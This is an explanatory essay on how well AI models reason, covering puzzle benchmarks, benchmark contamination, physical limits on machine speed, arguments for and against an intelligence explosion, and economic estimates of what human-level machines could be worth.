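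In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk cannot go on top of a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor can be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involve swapping colored checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

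Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both types fell to about zero. This happened at around 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and mostly at only three pairs in River Crossing, which takes 11 moves to solve.

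The reasoning models wrote less working as the puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers supplied the exact procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing when they didn't solve these puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models deliberately cut long answers short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When he asked four models for a short program that would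 print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded.

Lawsen's objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but his objection about length is weaker. He estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and he acknowledged that accuracy collapsed at well under 12. A model's ability to write a program that solves the puzzle is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the solution is in many programming textbooks. Lawsen also ran too few trials to measure accuracy well.

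Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models given 8 disks typically made their first mistake around move 40, long before the length of the answer could be a problem. Removing the randomness from one model's choices didn't prevent the collapse in accuracy.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely. The Tower of Hanoi results therefore show a weakness in following a long procedure without error.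 In River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The original River Crossing results are therefore weak evidence of how models handle larger problems.

That weakness turned out to be easier to fix than the word "collapse" suggests. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They divided the work into single moves and asked for each one in a fresh request that contained only the information needed for that move. They discarded badly formatted answers, which are more likely to be wrong, and repeated each request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes agree with one another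 (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / [*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ].

If a model has a 99 percent chance of getting each move right, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting 100 moves right without voting. If the winning answer must lead by four votes, the chance of error on each move falls to about 1 in 96 million, and the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 99 percent. This assumes that mistakes are independent, which is why it mattered to discard answers that looked unreliable. Relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

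People had already decided what counted as a single step, so the experiment shows that the system could execute steps reliably, not that it could plan them. But the models in Apple's study had failed to execute the steps when they were given the procedure.

### What one result can prove

One genuine success refutes the claim that no machine can do a certain task. A failure shows only that a particular model, with particular software around it and a limited budget, did not do the task on that occasion. It does not show that logic or physics rules the task out. For example, language models went from failing at the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks to solving it with 20 when people changed how they used them. If many different designs kept failing despite more data and computing power, that would be a reason to doubt that the task was feasible with such methods, but not that it was possible in principle.

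Success on one task doesn't establish human-level reasoning. It is evidence about other tasks only to the extent that they need the same abilities. It also counts only if the test measured what it was supposed to measure, and tests have often failed to do that.

### The record up to October 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released the test in March with a paper titled *ARC-AGI-3*, the leading models all scored below 1 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July.

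In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the model what is happening, carries out its actions and manages the information it works with. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing that information. The lower score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. But if the harness contains no hints about the environments, the higher score is a better guide to whether any machine can do the task, because the harness is part of the machine. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

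One of the hardest mathematics tests for AI was Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5 percent of the original 50 problems when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026), as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026), reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set in September and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved.

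The two percentages come from different sets of problems, so the corrections may account for some of the rise. But even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58 percent, far above the best model's 5 percent.

The nonprofit METR measures *time horizons* instead of scores. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and run models on the same tasks. They then fit a curve to each model's results to estimate the task length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time, which is its horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reported that the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

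In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops, the researchers need tasks that the model fails. When few tasks are long enough, one or two results can change the estimate a great deal. METR's figures are therefore good evidence that horizons grew quickly up to early 2026, but not of how long the latest ones are. A model with a 16-hour horizon also fails half the time on tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person.

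OpenAI (2026) went beyond test problems in October, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but this is usually much easier than checking a long proof. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs may contain errors, so not all 722 can be counted as established theorems. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because automatic checking lets developers reward correct proofs during training, while no comparable check exists for decisions such as whether to close a factory.

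### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Developers train models on so much of the web that test questions and their answers can end up in the training data. This is called *contamination*, and it can make memory look like reasoning. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which Deng and colleagues hid one wrong option in each of a set of multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could still guess the hidden option, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination.

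SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a benchmark failing. Models must fix real faults in public software, and their fixes are checked with the software's own tests. The top models were scoring around 80 percent when OpenAI stopped reporting results in February 2026. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

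Memorized solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the full set of 500, so an excellent programmer might have lost marks on many of them. A score of 80 percent could therefore come from a very able model or from one that had memorized solutions.

A replacement called SWE-bench Pro uses some private company code to limit contamination. When it was released, leading models scored roughly 23 percent on it, while similar models scored over 70 percent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so nobody knows how much of the gap is due to contamination.

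Companies can also improve their scores by choosing which ones to publish. Singh and colleagues found that some had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. Even if every version were equally good, the highest of many noisy scores would tend to overstate the model's quality.

Contamination is a much less plausible explanation when a model proves a new theorem, because a model can't memorize a proof that nobody has written. Someone who thinks the model only repeats its training data would have to find the proof, or something very close to it, in earlier work.

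Some failures are also hard to attribute to the test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but they suggest that a system can carry out a whole research project and still not produce research that experts accept.

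## How far beyond human speed and ability a machine could go

A machine that reasoned as well as a person might surpass people by doing the same thinking faster, or by thinking better. We can roughly estimate the possible speed from known physics. Ability is much harder to measure, and it matters most to the boldest predictions, in which machines keep redesigning themselves until they are far more capable than people.

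### Signals in brains and in chips

The fastest human nerve fibers carry signals at roughly 100 meters a second. Signals in electronic devices travel at around 100 million meters a second, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020), which is about a million times faster. Neurons also fire slowly. Those in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, typically fire a few times a second, while an ordinary graphics chip goes through about a billion cycles a second, according to Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024).

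These ratios don't mean that a computer thinks a million times faster than a person. A brain has about 10^11 neurons working at once, and a chip may need many cycles to reproduce what one of them does. Much of a computer's work is also moving data. A more useful measure is the amount of arithmetic a computer would have to do each second to match a brain.

### How much computing a brain's work takes

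Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). He measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a machine performs each second on numbers in a kind of scientific notation.

Carlsmith's main estimate starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 or so synapses, each of which receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. If a computer needs only one operation to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10^13 and 10^15 FLOP/s. Allowing up to 100 operations per signal, to cover learning and the finer workings of synapses, raises the top of the range to 10^17. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10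 percent.

He calls these figures back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they could be wrong in either direction. If a simulation has to update every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a signal arrives, it needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before any allowance for complications. But counting parts can also greatly overstate the requirement. Someone who didn't understand a graphics chip might estimate its power by allowing one operation per cycle for each of its 20 billion transistors. They would get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip delivers.

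That chip, which delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, cost around $10,000 in 2020. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with a budget of about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If 10^15 is enough for one brain, Fugaku could do the arithmetic for a brain running at 400 times human speed, provided its processors could share the work efficiently. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication keep up, which they often don't. The estimates also don't cover how hard it would be to find the right software. Nobody in 2020 had software that made Fugaku reason like a person, so computing power was probably not the main thing missing.

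### The Landauer limit

Physics also sets a minimum energy cost for a common step in computing. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy into the surroundings, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

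A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Brains use far more energy than this limit requires. Carlsmith reports that each firing of a cortical neuron uses tens of billions of times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, and Zheng and Meister estimate that each firing conveys only about 2 bits. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, each operation uses 2 × 10^-14 joules, about 7 million times the minimum for one bit. Across the full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the multiple falls from 700 million to 70,000. The graphics chip uses about a billion times the minimum per operation.

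Engineers can't expect to close the whole gap. An ordinary digital circuit erases at least 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers, so even at the minimum energy per erased bit, a 20-watt machine could do only about 10^19 such multiplications a second. Carlsmith also cites a view that conventional chips are expected to level off at 1,000 to 100,000 times that minimum. A reversible computer would escape the limit by avoiding most erasures, but building a useful one would require far more precise engineering than anybody can do now.

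Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit, but it does not limit speed. A brain runs on 20 watts, while a machine drawing one megawatt uses as much power as 50,000 brains.

### Ten bits a second

People are also slow in how much information their behavior carries, which Zheng and Meister estimate at only about 10 bits a second. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds and took in the roughly 65 bits needed to specify its arrangement, or about 12 bits a second. Other activities in their survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits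 to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. By comparison, the cones in one eye can take in over a billion bits a second.

The measure counts only differences that affect the result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. It therefore measures how quickly people produce results, not how much thinking goes into them. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 legal moves conveys 5 bits, however good the move is.

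Zheng and Meister point out that people follow only one train of thought at a time. Even grandmasters examine possible moves one by one, whereas a machine with enough hardware could examine thousands at once. This point is more important here than their conclusion that machines will excel at every task people now do, which they base simply on computing power doubling every two years. That conclusion doesn't follow, because more computing power doesn't help somebody who doesn't know what to compute.

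Language models already write much faster than people. Commercial services commonly produce about 50 to 200 tokens a second, or 40 to 150 words, while a narrator reads aloud at under 3 words a second. At the 5 bits a word used for the typist, 100 words a second is 500 bits a second. But a reasoning model may use most of its tokens on intermediate working, so the answer arrives more slowly.

### The Bun port

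A 2026 programming project gives some idea of what this speed is worth in practice. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate Bun's code from the language Zig into another called Rust.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner set up four groups of 16 agents, which translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in about two days. Each change went through two reviews for faults. The new code then would not compile into a program that could run, and the agents took about 12 hours to fix roughly 1,600 errors. The whole job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at the standard price for using the model, according to *The Rustification of Bun*. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a full year to do it by hand.

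On those figures the agents finished about 33 times sooner, but much of the gain probably came from running 64 of them day and night, so it doesn't show that each one worked 33 times faster than a programmer. If all 64 ran throughout the first two days, they spent about 3,000 hours on the rewrite alone. A team of three programmers might spend 5,400 hours over a year on the entire job.

The port is also close to an ideal case for a machine. The old program specified what the new one had to do, whereas most projects don't begin with a working version of the product. Bun also had a large set of tests to check the new version against, and devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reported in May that it passed 99.8 percent of them. The agents followed a process designed by a person, with trial runs and hostile reviews, that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called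 extremely sophisticated.

The figure of a year is only Sumner's estimate, because no human team did the same job for comparison. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. But the Rust version does seem to work. Willison found evidence that it was running inside Anthropic's programming tool, apparently on millions of devices.

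### What speed cannot buy

Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, expresses this exactly. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

times faster. Suppose a biology project takes 70 days, with 56 spent on thinking and 14 on waiting for cells to grow. Thinking 100 times faster reduces the 56 days to about 13 hours. The project now takes about 14.6 days, so it goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only the remaining 13 hours, so no speed of thought can make this project more than five times as fast.

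A faster thinker could sometimes shorten the wait for results by getting more out of old data, running several experiments at once, or designing one experiment that replaces three. But some waits are very hard to avoid. Finding out what a drug does to people over ten years takes ten years, unless some earlier sign reliably predicts it.

Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law in its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as the company's Claude models produced more code, human review became the constraint. Reviewing code is a kind of thinking, so machines could do it too, but people would then have to rely on code that no person had checked.

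Speed also helps little with problems whose difficulty grows exponentially with their size. A machine 1,000 times faster could check truth tables with only about ten more variables in the same time.

### Whether human ability is near a ceiling

It would be a strange coincidence if people were the best reasoners that physics allows, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, part of a 2022 exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker. He points out that the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited supply of energy restricted the size of the human brain. There was also no evolutionary pressure for people to be good at subjects such as algebraic number theory. Machine designers can ignore these restrictions, though they face others.

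Pinker objects that the idea of "superintelligence" treats intelligence as a single quantity that someone could keep increasing. He accepts that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, but he compares the overall score to a pentathlon score. Better swimmers may also be better fencers on average, yet nobody learns how bodies work, or how to build a "superathlete", by imagining a higher score. Simple programs have beaten people at parts of IQ tests since the 1970s, but this did not help cure cancer. He also compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. Engineers can build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but no single "superpower" produces both abilities.

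Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century skeptic could have said the same of the computer. A single device that could play music, manage money, simulate physics and send messages around the world would have seemed absurd then, but computers now do all of these things. Pinker also argued that successes in AI came from engineering aimed at particular problems. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because the same language models write programs, translate and prove theorems. But his warning about data is still a good one. He said that nobody can cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures, because no such collection exists.

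Pinker is right that a high test score doesn't explain how to build anything. But a machine could exceed people at research, planning and persuasion without intelligence being a single quantity. Aaronson's argument about the limits on brains would apply to each ability separately.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good argued that machines would build better machines. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

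Even if every machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. Chalmers fills this gap in the argument with his *proportionality thesis*, that a designer's skill at making intelligent systems always rises in proportion to the designer's own intelligence. If every generation is 10 percent better than the one before, 100 generations multiply the original ability almost 14,000 times. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

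In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it, so a machine could become much more intelligent without getting much better at designing its successor. He also argued that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This second argument is sound, but it only refutes arguments based on speed alone. To test the first, researchers can measure whether ability at AI research improves along with other abilities.

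The fullest attack is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), by the philosopher David Thorstad. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by observing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and designed no computers.

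Bostrom makes a stronger assumption than Chalmers. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it divided by *recalcitrance*, the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also *falls* in proportion as intelligence rises, the equation becomes

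d*I*/d*t* = *cI*²,

whose solution goes to infinity in a finite time. In the version Thorstad discusses, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. No real quantity does that, so the model must fail at some point, and the question is how far growth gets first.

Thorstad thinks recalcitrance rises because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because chipmakers did vastly more research. The productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18. He adds that growth may run into shortages of energy, materials and factories, and that a single bottleneck is enough to slow it.

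These are good reasons to doubt that growth would accelerate indefinitely, but the figures for chips still leave room for acceleration. An 18-fold rise in difficulty over about 21 doublings means each doubling took about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers could multiply as chips improve, because twice the computing power can run up to twice as many of them. If that raised useful research effort by more than 14 percent each time, the doublings would come faster and faster even though each was harder to achieve. It might not, since extra researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same computers, and new chips need factories that take years to build. Improving AI designs may also get harder more quickly than improving chips did.

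Thorstad's other main argument is that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. Whether gains are linear depends on the scale. A player who gains 400 points on the usual chess rating scale multiplies their odds against a given opponent by about ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons, which came later, grew exponentially up to early 2026, although nobody knows how a longer horizon translates into ability to design AI.

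Thorstad is right to demand strong evidence for a sustained explosion, and nobody has supplied it. But his objections leave room for machines well beyond human ability. He allows that harder ideas may be no great obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Even at a constant growth rate, machine intelligence would grow a thousandfold in 20 years if it doubled every two years.

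### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Good's argument depends on machines contributing to their own improvement, and they have begun to. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing about 80 percent of the company's code (a headline in The Decoder put the share above 90 percent). In a later post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in its AI research and development. They rated Claude as "leading" 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, with people still supervising.

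Neither percentage measures how much faster the research goes. Coding is only one part of research, and programmers who no longer type code may spend the time saved on checking it. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Doubling the pace would require eliminating the equivalent of half the work.

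The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, and that the median respondent thought Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025 with much weaker tools, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterward that it had made them faster. Even an accurate figure for individual output would overstate the effect on research if much of the extra output was work that people would not otherwise have bothered to do.

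How well machines choose what to try next may better indicate whether they can improve themselves, because people have found this the hardest part of research to hand over. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared models' choices of the next step in research sessions with the choices people had made. The best model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025, about even with people, and 64 percent in April 2026. But picking the next step is easier than deciding which project is worth starting, and Anthropic still considers people better at that. The two projects in which Kirgis and colleagues' agents fell short support that view.

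In its June essay, Anthropic thought progress was unlikely to stall because it saw no sign of the trend flattening. It thought it was on a path where efficiency keeps improving while people set the direction, and treated full self-improvement as a separate possibility. None of these figures establishes a sustained doubling in the pace of research, which would be stronger evidence for Good's loop. Faster progress alone wouldn't be enough, because AI companies keep adding staff and computing power, which would speed up research even if the machines contributed nothing. Measuring how long a company takes to make equal improvements with the same staff and computing budget would be a better test. If those intervals kept shrinking as machines took over more of the work, each improvement would be speeding up the next, as Good expected. Lengthening intervals would mean that new ideas were becoming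 harder to find, as Thorstad argued, and that the machines' help wasn't making up for it.

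## The case that human-level machines would be worth a large multiple of today's economy

The most optimistic economic arguments about human-level machines start from the fact that nobody can manufacture workers. A haulage company can buy another truck within weeks, but another driver takes about two decades to raise and train. If machines could do the driver's job, and nearly everyone else's, the supply of workers would depend on how many machines people chose to build.

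### The economic terms

The *labor share* is the part of total income that people earn by working. The rest goes to the owners of capital and land as profit, interest and rent. *Capital* means the machines, buildings and software that people use to produce things. People can *accumulate* capital by using some of this year's output to make more of it, which they can't do with land or, so far, with workers.

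The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily firms replace one input with another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Suppose machines and people start out equally important, and the number of machines then rises a hundredfold while the number of people stays the same. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, output rises about 50-fold. With an elasticity of 1, it rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it never quite doubles, no matter how many machines there are.

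*Present value* is what a future income is worth today. At a *discount rate* of 5 percent, $105 a year from now is worth $100 today. An income of $5 a year forever is also worth $100, because $100 invested at 5 percent would pay $5 a year. The present value of a constant income that never ends is therefore the yearly amount divided by the discount rate.

### The wage bill

The simplest estimate of what human-level machines could be worth is what people now earn by working. Dawn's *Labour income falls amid rising inequality* (2024) reports that the UN's International Labour Organization put labor's share of world income at 52.3 percent from 2022 to 2024. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026. If the share hasn't changed, people will earn about $66 trillion by working that year. That figure uses market exchange rates. If the same goods counted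 at the same price in every country, world output would be $222.8 trillion and labor income about $117 trillion.

Neither figure is a forecast of what the machines would add. Human-level reasoning covers only the work people do by thinking, and much of the wage bill pays for lifting, cooking and nursing, which would also require capable robots. The price of a task also tends to fall sharply once machines can do it cheaply. Calculator makers, for example, earn far less than it would cost to pay clerks to do the same arithmetic.

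Human-level machines could also be worth more than the wage bill, because people buy far more of a service when it gets cheap. For example, people now buy video games that run on billions of calculations, which nobody in 1940 would have paid clerks to do.

### Russell's $13.5 quadrillion

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimates the value of a particular goal. He supposes that machines give everyone on Earth the living standard of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States, which he calls respectable. This would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the present value of the gain is

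($750 trillion − $76 trillion) / 0.05 ≈ $13.5 quadrillion.

Russell points out that output per person rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010, but that this required railways, electricity, computers and many other inventions. He thinks general-purpose AI could produce another tenfold rise without inventing anything new, by applying what people already know more effectively and on a larger scale. Everyone could in principle call on the equivalent of a whole organization of software and robots that could design and build a bridge or teach children to read. He warns that companies or countries might hoard the technology, and that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive.

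The calculation assumes the tenfold rise, so it can't be evidence that machines would cause it. Its result is also sensitive to when the gain starts and how much people discount the future. The table uses 2026 output of $126.3 trillion and keeps Russell's target of $750 trillion a year.

| Discount rate | Full gain starts now | Full gain starts after a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $20.8 quadrillion | $11.5 quadrillion |
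| 5 percent | $12.5 quadrillion | $4.7 quadrillion |
| 10 percent | $6.2 quadrillion | $0.9 quadrillion |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the machines do the same thing in every case. Russell's own figures are $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in and $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty.

Updating only the starting output makes much less difference. At a 5 percent discount rate with no delay, it lowers the estimate from $13.5 quadrillion to $12.5 quadrillion. But if output rises by the same multiple as in Russell's example, the target is about $1,250 trillion and the estimate becomes $22.4 quadrillion. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on the chosen target.

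Russell's estimate also assumes that output would not grow without the machines. If it instead grew at 2.5 percent a year without them, it would reach $750 trillion in about 72 years anyway, and the machines would only have brought that date forward. Counting only the gain until then gives about $10.3 quadrillion, which is still most of the $12.5 quadrillion because a 5 percent discount rate gives little weight to distant years.

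In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) put the minimum "cash value" of human-level machines at around $15 quadrillion. The word "cash" is misleading because much of the gain would reach people as lower prices, and nobody could sell or collect it.

### A workforce that people could build

Russell doesn't model how output would rise. The fullest argument that it would rise quickly comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which weighs a dozen arguments for and against. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

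1. Output depends on labor, capital and ideas.
2. If machines can do people's jobs, investors can add workers in the same way that they add capital.
3. Doubling the workers and the capital about doubles output, since people could build a second factory just like the first.
4. Some of the extra output pays for research. A new idea can improve every factory at once, because using it in one place doesn't use it up.
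5. Doubling investment therefore more than doubles output, and the larger output pays for a larger round of investment.

In symbols, output is *Y* = *AK*^*β*, where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is everything people can accumulate, now including machine workers. The exponent *β* measures how much output rises when *K* does. Technology improves at the rate

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(−*φ*) *I*^*λ*,

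where *I* is investment in research. A larger *φ* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as technology advances, and a smaller *λ* means that extra researchers add less, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. Growth accelerates if

*λ*/*φ* + *β* > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu take *λ*/*φ* to be about 0.32, based on research into how quickly ideas have become harder to find in the American economy. At that value, each doubling of research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 percent. If *β* is 1, doubling everything multiplies output by about 2.5, and growth speeds up. The break-even value of *β* is 0.68, at which doubling everything exactly doubles output.

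Today's economy falls well short of that. When the number of workers can't respond to investment, *K* includes only ordinary capital, whose exponent *β* is about 0.3. The sum is then 0.62, so investment alone brings diminishing returns. Machines that replaced labor completely would raise *β* from 0.3 to near 1, and the argument depends almost entirely on that change.

History offers some support. Before about 1900, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up over the centuries. Then families became smaller as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra workers, and growth stopped accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu credit this account partly to Tom Davidson, who argued in 2021 that AI could restore this feedback. They also acknowledge that estimates of output in the distant past are unreliable, and that some economists think institutions such as property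 rights explain growth better than population size does.

The condition determines whether growth speeds up, but not how fast it gets. Taken literally, the equation implies that output reaches infinity in a finite time, as Bostrom's equation does for intelligence, so it has to fail at some point. It could fail early if machines left some necessary tasks to people, because part of the workforce could then not be increased through investment. The economists Charles Jones and Pascual Restrepo have studied such bottlenecks.

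### The $15,000 worker

In another argument, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and ask how fast output would grow if people simply kept building machine workers and the equipment to go with them. They call growth *explosive* if world output in some year is at least 30 percent above its previous peak. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

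Let *s* be the fraction of output that people save and invest, and let *c* be the cost of a machine that does as much work as an average American worker. With figures for the American economy, growth passes 30 percent a year if

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000.

Dividing Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations a second for a brain by the operations a second that computing hardware delivers per dollar gives an estimate of about $15,000 for *c*. The condition then holds if people save at least 20 percent of output, a rate that Western countries have often reached and several East Asian countries have far exceeded. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the machines lower the growth rate only slightly.

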